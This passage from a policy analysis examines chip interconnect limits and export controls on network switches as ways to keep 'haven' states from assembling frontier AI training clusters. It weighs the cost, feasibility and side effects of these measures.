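It is hard to say how low that is. In 2023, when BIS removed link speed from its controls on AI chips, it also asked for comments on ways to limit connections between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the idea as a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside an authorised pod.

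The Llama 3 example suggests that this would be too generous. Suppose a pod holds 128 H100s, enough for one copy of Llama 3 405B, and each accelerator may send and receive 1 gigabyte per second across the pod's boundary. Exchanging 13 gigabytes of gradients would take 13 seconds, so each training step would take about 19 seconds instead of 6.5, only three times as long. Slowing training a hundredfold would require a limit 50 times lower, about 20 megabytes per second. The limit would have to be lower still if developers used low-communication training. Ansari found no quantitative study of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing.

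*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* also describes a later variant, the adjustable cap. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator could raise or lower the number of chips allowed to connect, depending on what the owner had permission to do. One way to enforce the cap would be to encrypt all traffic leaving a chip and give the keys only to authorised partners. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic between it and the server's main processor, but it would probably need similar circuits for NVLink.

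Nobody has built either mechanism into an accelerator. Several practical problems also remain:

- Chips fail often in large clusters, so the maker needs a secure way to admit replacements to a pod.
- Network cards and switches see only the devices directly attached to them, so they don't know how large the whole cluster is.
- If the limit sits in switches, it could slow ordinary users who share them.
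- A few compromised devices might be enough to carry combined gradients between pods.

Estimates of how soon such limits could be ready vary, partly because they cover different kinds of limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate of under a year for a version based mainly on network settings and changes to equipment, and expect limits inside the chips to take several years. Ansari rates limits on a data centre's network as near-term but limits inside the chip as speculative. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) likewise describes enforcement mechanisms as mostly policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. Even after a maker has developed a new chip, replacing the old ones takes years.

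Two projects from 2026 try to limit traffic without new chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested a prototype on two servers with two A100s each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes per second, below the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second.

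They also tried DiLoCo, a method in which the servers train separately and combine their results only every 500 steps. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected it because each exchange caused a burst of traffic far above anything inference produced. The main weakness is that the monitoring software runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify its reports. The prototype also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

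Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a stricter design that the company has not yet built or tested. A device outside each 72-GPU rack would limit the rack's traffic to 1 gigabit per second, or about 14 megabits per second for each GPU. A router would send requests to racks at random, so that one rack could not reliably pass partial results to another. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters, which it takes to be ten times the size of today's largest, would need at least 350 times as much hardware or time. That estimate comes from an analysis by an AI model and depends heavily on the size of the model being trained. The design would not stop a single rack from reaching 10^24 operations in about four months.

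Unlike a refusal to sell switches, a limit built into an accelerator could not be escaped by finding old, second-hand or Chinese switches. Banks and telephone companies could also keep buying whatever switches they liked. But none of the three imagined havens has such accelerators. Limits outside the chip could cover existing hardware, but only if the owner let inspectors install devices and watch the data centre. Withholding switches requires neither new chips nor the haven's cooperation.

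These mechanisms are therefore more useful as conditions of sale. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests that exporters might meet security requirements by selling AI chips in fixed sets or with reduced bandwidth. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposes that the United States rent computing power to China through the cloud instead of selling it chips, because the provider could cut off access at any time. The same approach would work for a haven willing to accept it. The provider would own the network and could decide how many accelerators each customer may connect.

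### What a refusal would cost

The suppliers would lose little in AI sales by refusing, since the Nvidia haven would buy only once, spending about $400 million on 1,200 of the newest switches.

Suppliers could lose more by refusing ordinary customers than by refusing the AI order. If the haven accounts for 1% of the world's spending on data-centre Ethernet switches, then at $10 billion a quarter worldwide it would normally spend $400 million a year, as much as the whole AI order. A refusal that covered every fast switch would deprive suppliers of that business each year it lasted.

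The lost income would still be small for Nvidia or Broadcom. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* warns that overly tight controls could deprive American technology companies of the income that pays for their next products, but losing sales to one small haven could hardly have that effect. The warning would apply if members treated China as a haven.

The haven's hospitals, universities and companies would bear much of the harm if the refusal covered their switches too. Sastry and colleagues note that export controls aimed at a whole country can block beneficial work, including research that would help the states imposing the controls. Such controls can also make researchers think governments are targeting them because of where they come from.

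The most lasting drawback of withholding switches may be that rival suppliers develop faster. Sastry and colleagues list this among the side effects of controls on AI chips, and CNAS reports that supporters of Nvidia's H20 sales to China make the same argument. A small haven is unlikely to design its own switch chips, but its order could help a company that already designs them. If the mixed haven joined all 100,000 accelerators with switches built on Centec's 25.6 Tb/s chips, it would spend about $350 million on the switches, more than twice Centec's 2024 revenue. Centec would receive only the part that pays for the chips, but it would also gain experience with a very large network.

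If members withheld switches from a haven, other governments that feared being refused next would have a reason to buy some Chinese switches in advance, even if they were slower. The refusal would also give China's state data centres another reason to replace Broadcom's switches. Each new customer would help Chinese makers catch up, so withholding switches could have less effect the next time members tried it.

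### Whether the refusal is worth the effort

The strongest argument for withholding switches is that it supplements controls on accelerators. It can limit the use of accelerators that the haven bought before those controls began, which is otherwise very hard to do without inspections or force. Governments can also impose it while engineers are still developing limits inside the chips. If the Nvidia haven had to wait six months for its network, it could not use that time to train a model with several times as much computing as Grok 4. Members could use those months to negotiate or prepare a stronger response.

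A refusal could also signal to other possible havens that stockpiling accelerators doesn't guarantee a working cluster. But the signal would be weak, because members give up so little by refusing that it would be little evidence of what else they would do. It could also backfire, because a government that learned of the plan early could order its switches along with its accelerators, and then the refusal would not even cause a delay.

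Members might learn more by requiring suppliers to report large orders than by refusing them. An order for 1,200 of the newest switches would show that the haven was about to connect its accelerators into a cluster, and roughly how many. If suppliers refuse every order, the haven will buy through resellers, and members may not find out until the cluster is running. Members could combine the two measures by requiring a licence for each sale, because the haven's first application would warn them, although a careful haven would not apply.

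The main argument against withholding switches is that members have limited influence over other governments and could use it better elsewhere. The United States could stop most legal sales of new American switch chips largely by itself, but cutting off the alternatives would require help from many other governments. Malaysia, for example, would have to restrict exports of ordinary networking equipment from Broadcom's warehouse there, just after starting to control AI chips. Members might do better to ask Malaysia to enforce its AI chip controls more strictly.

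Withholding accelerators is also more likely than withholding switches to have some effect even if it only partly succeeds. A haven loses a tenth of its computing power if members intercept a tenth of its accelerators. But it can replace a tenth of its switches for about $40 million if they are intercepted, or leave out some upper-tier switches and accept a slightly slower network.

A narrow refusal would avoid most of these drawbacks. The United States already requires licences for accelerators going to a named haven, and could extend that requirement to new high-capacity switch chips and switches containing them without asking other governments to control old Ethernet equipment. The rule would constrain the Nvidia haven if it had ordered its racks but not its network, but would have little effect on the Huawei and mixed havens.
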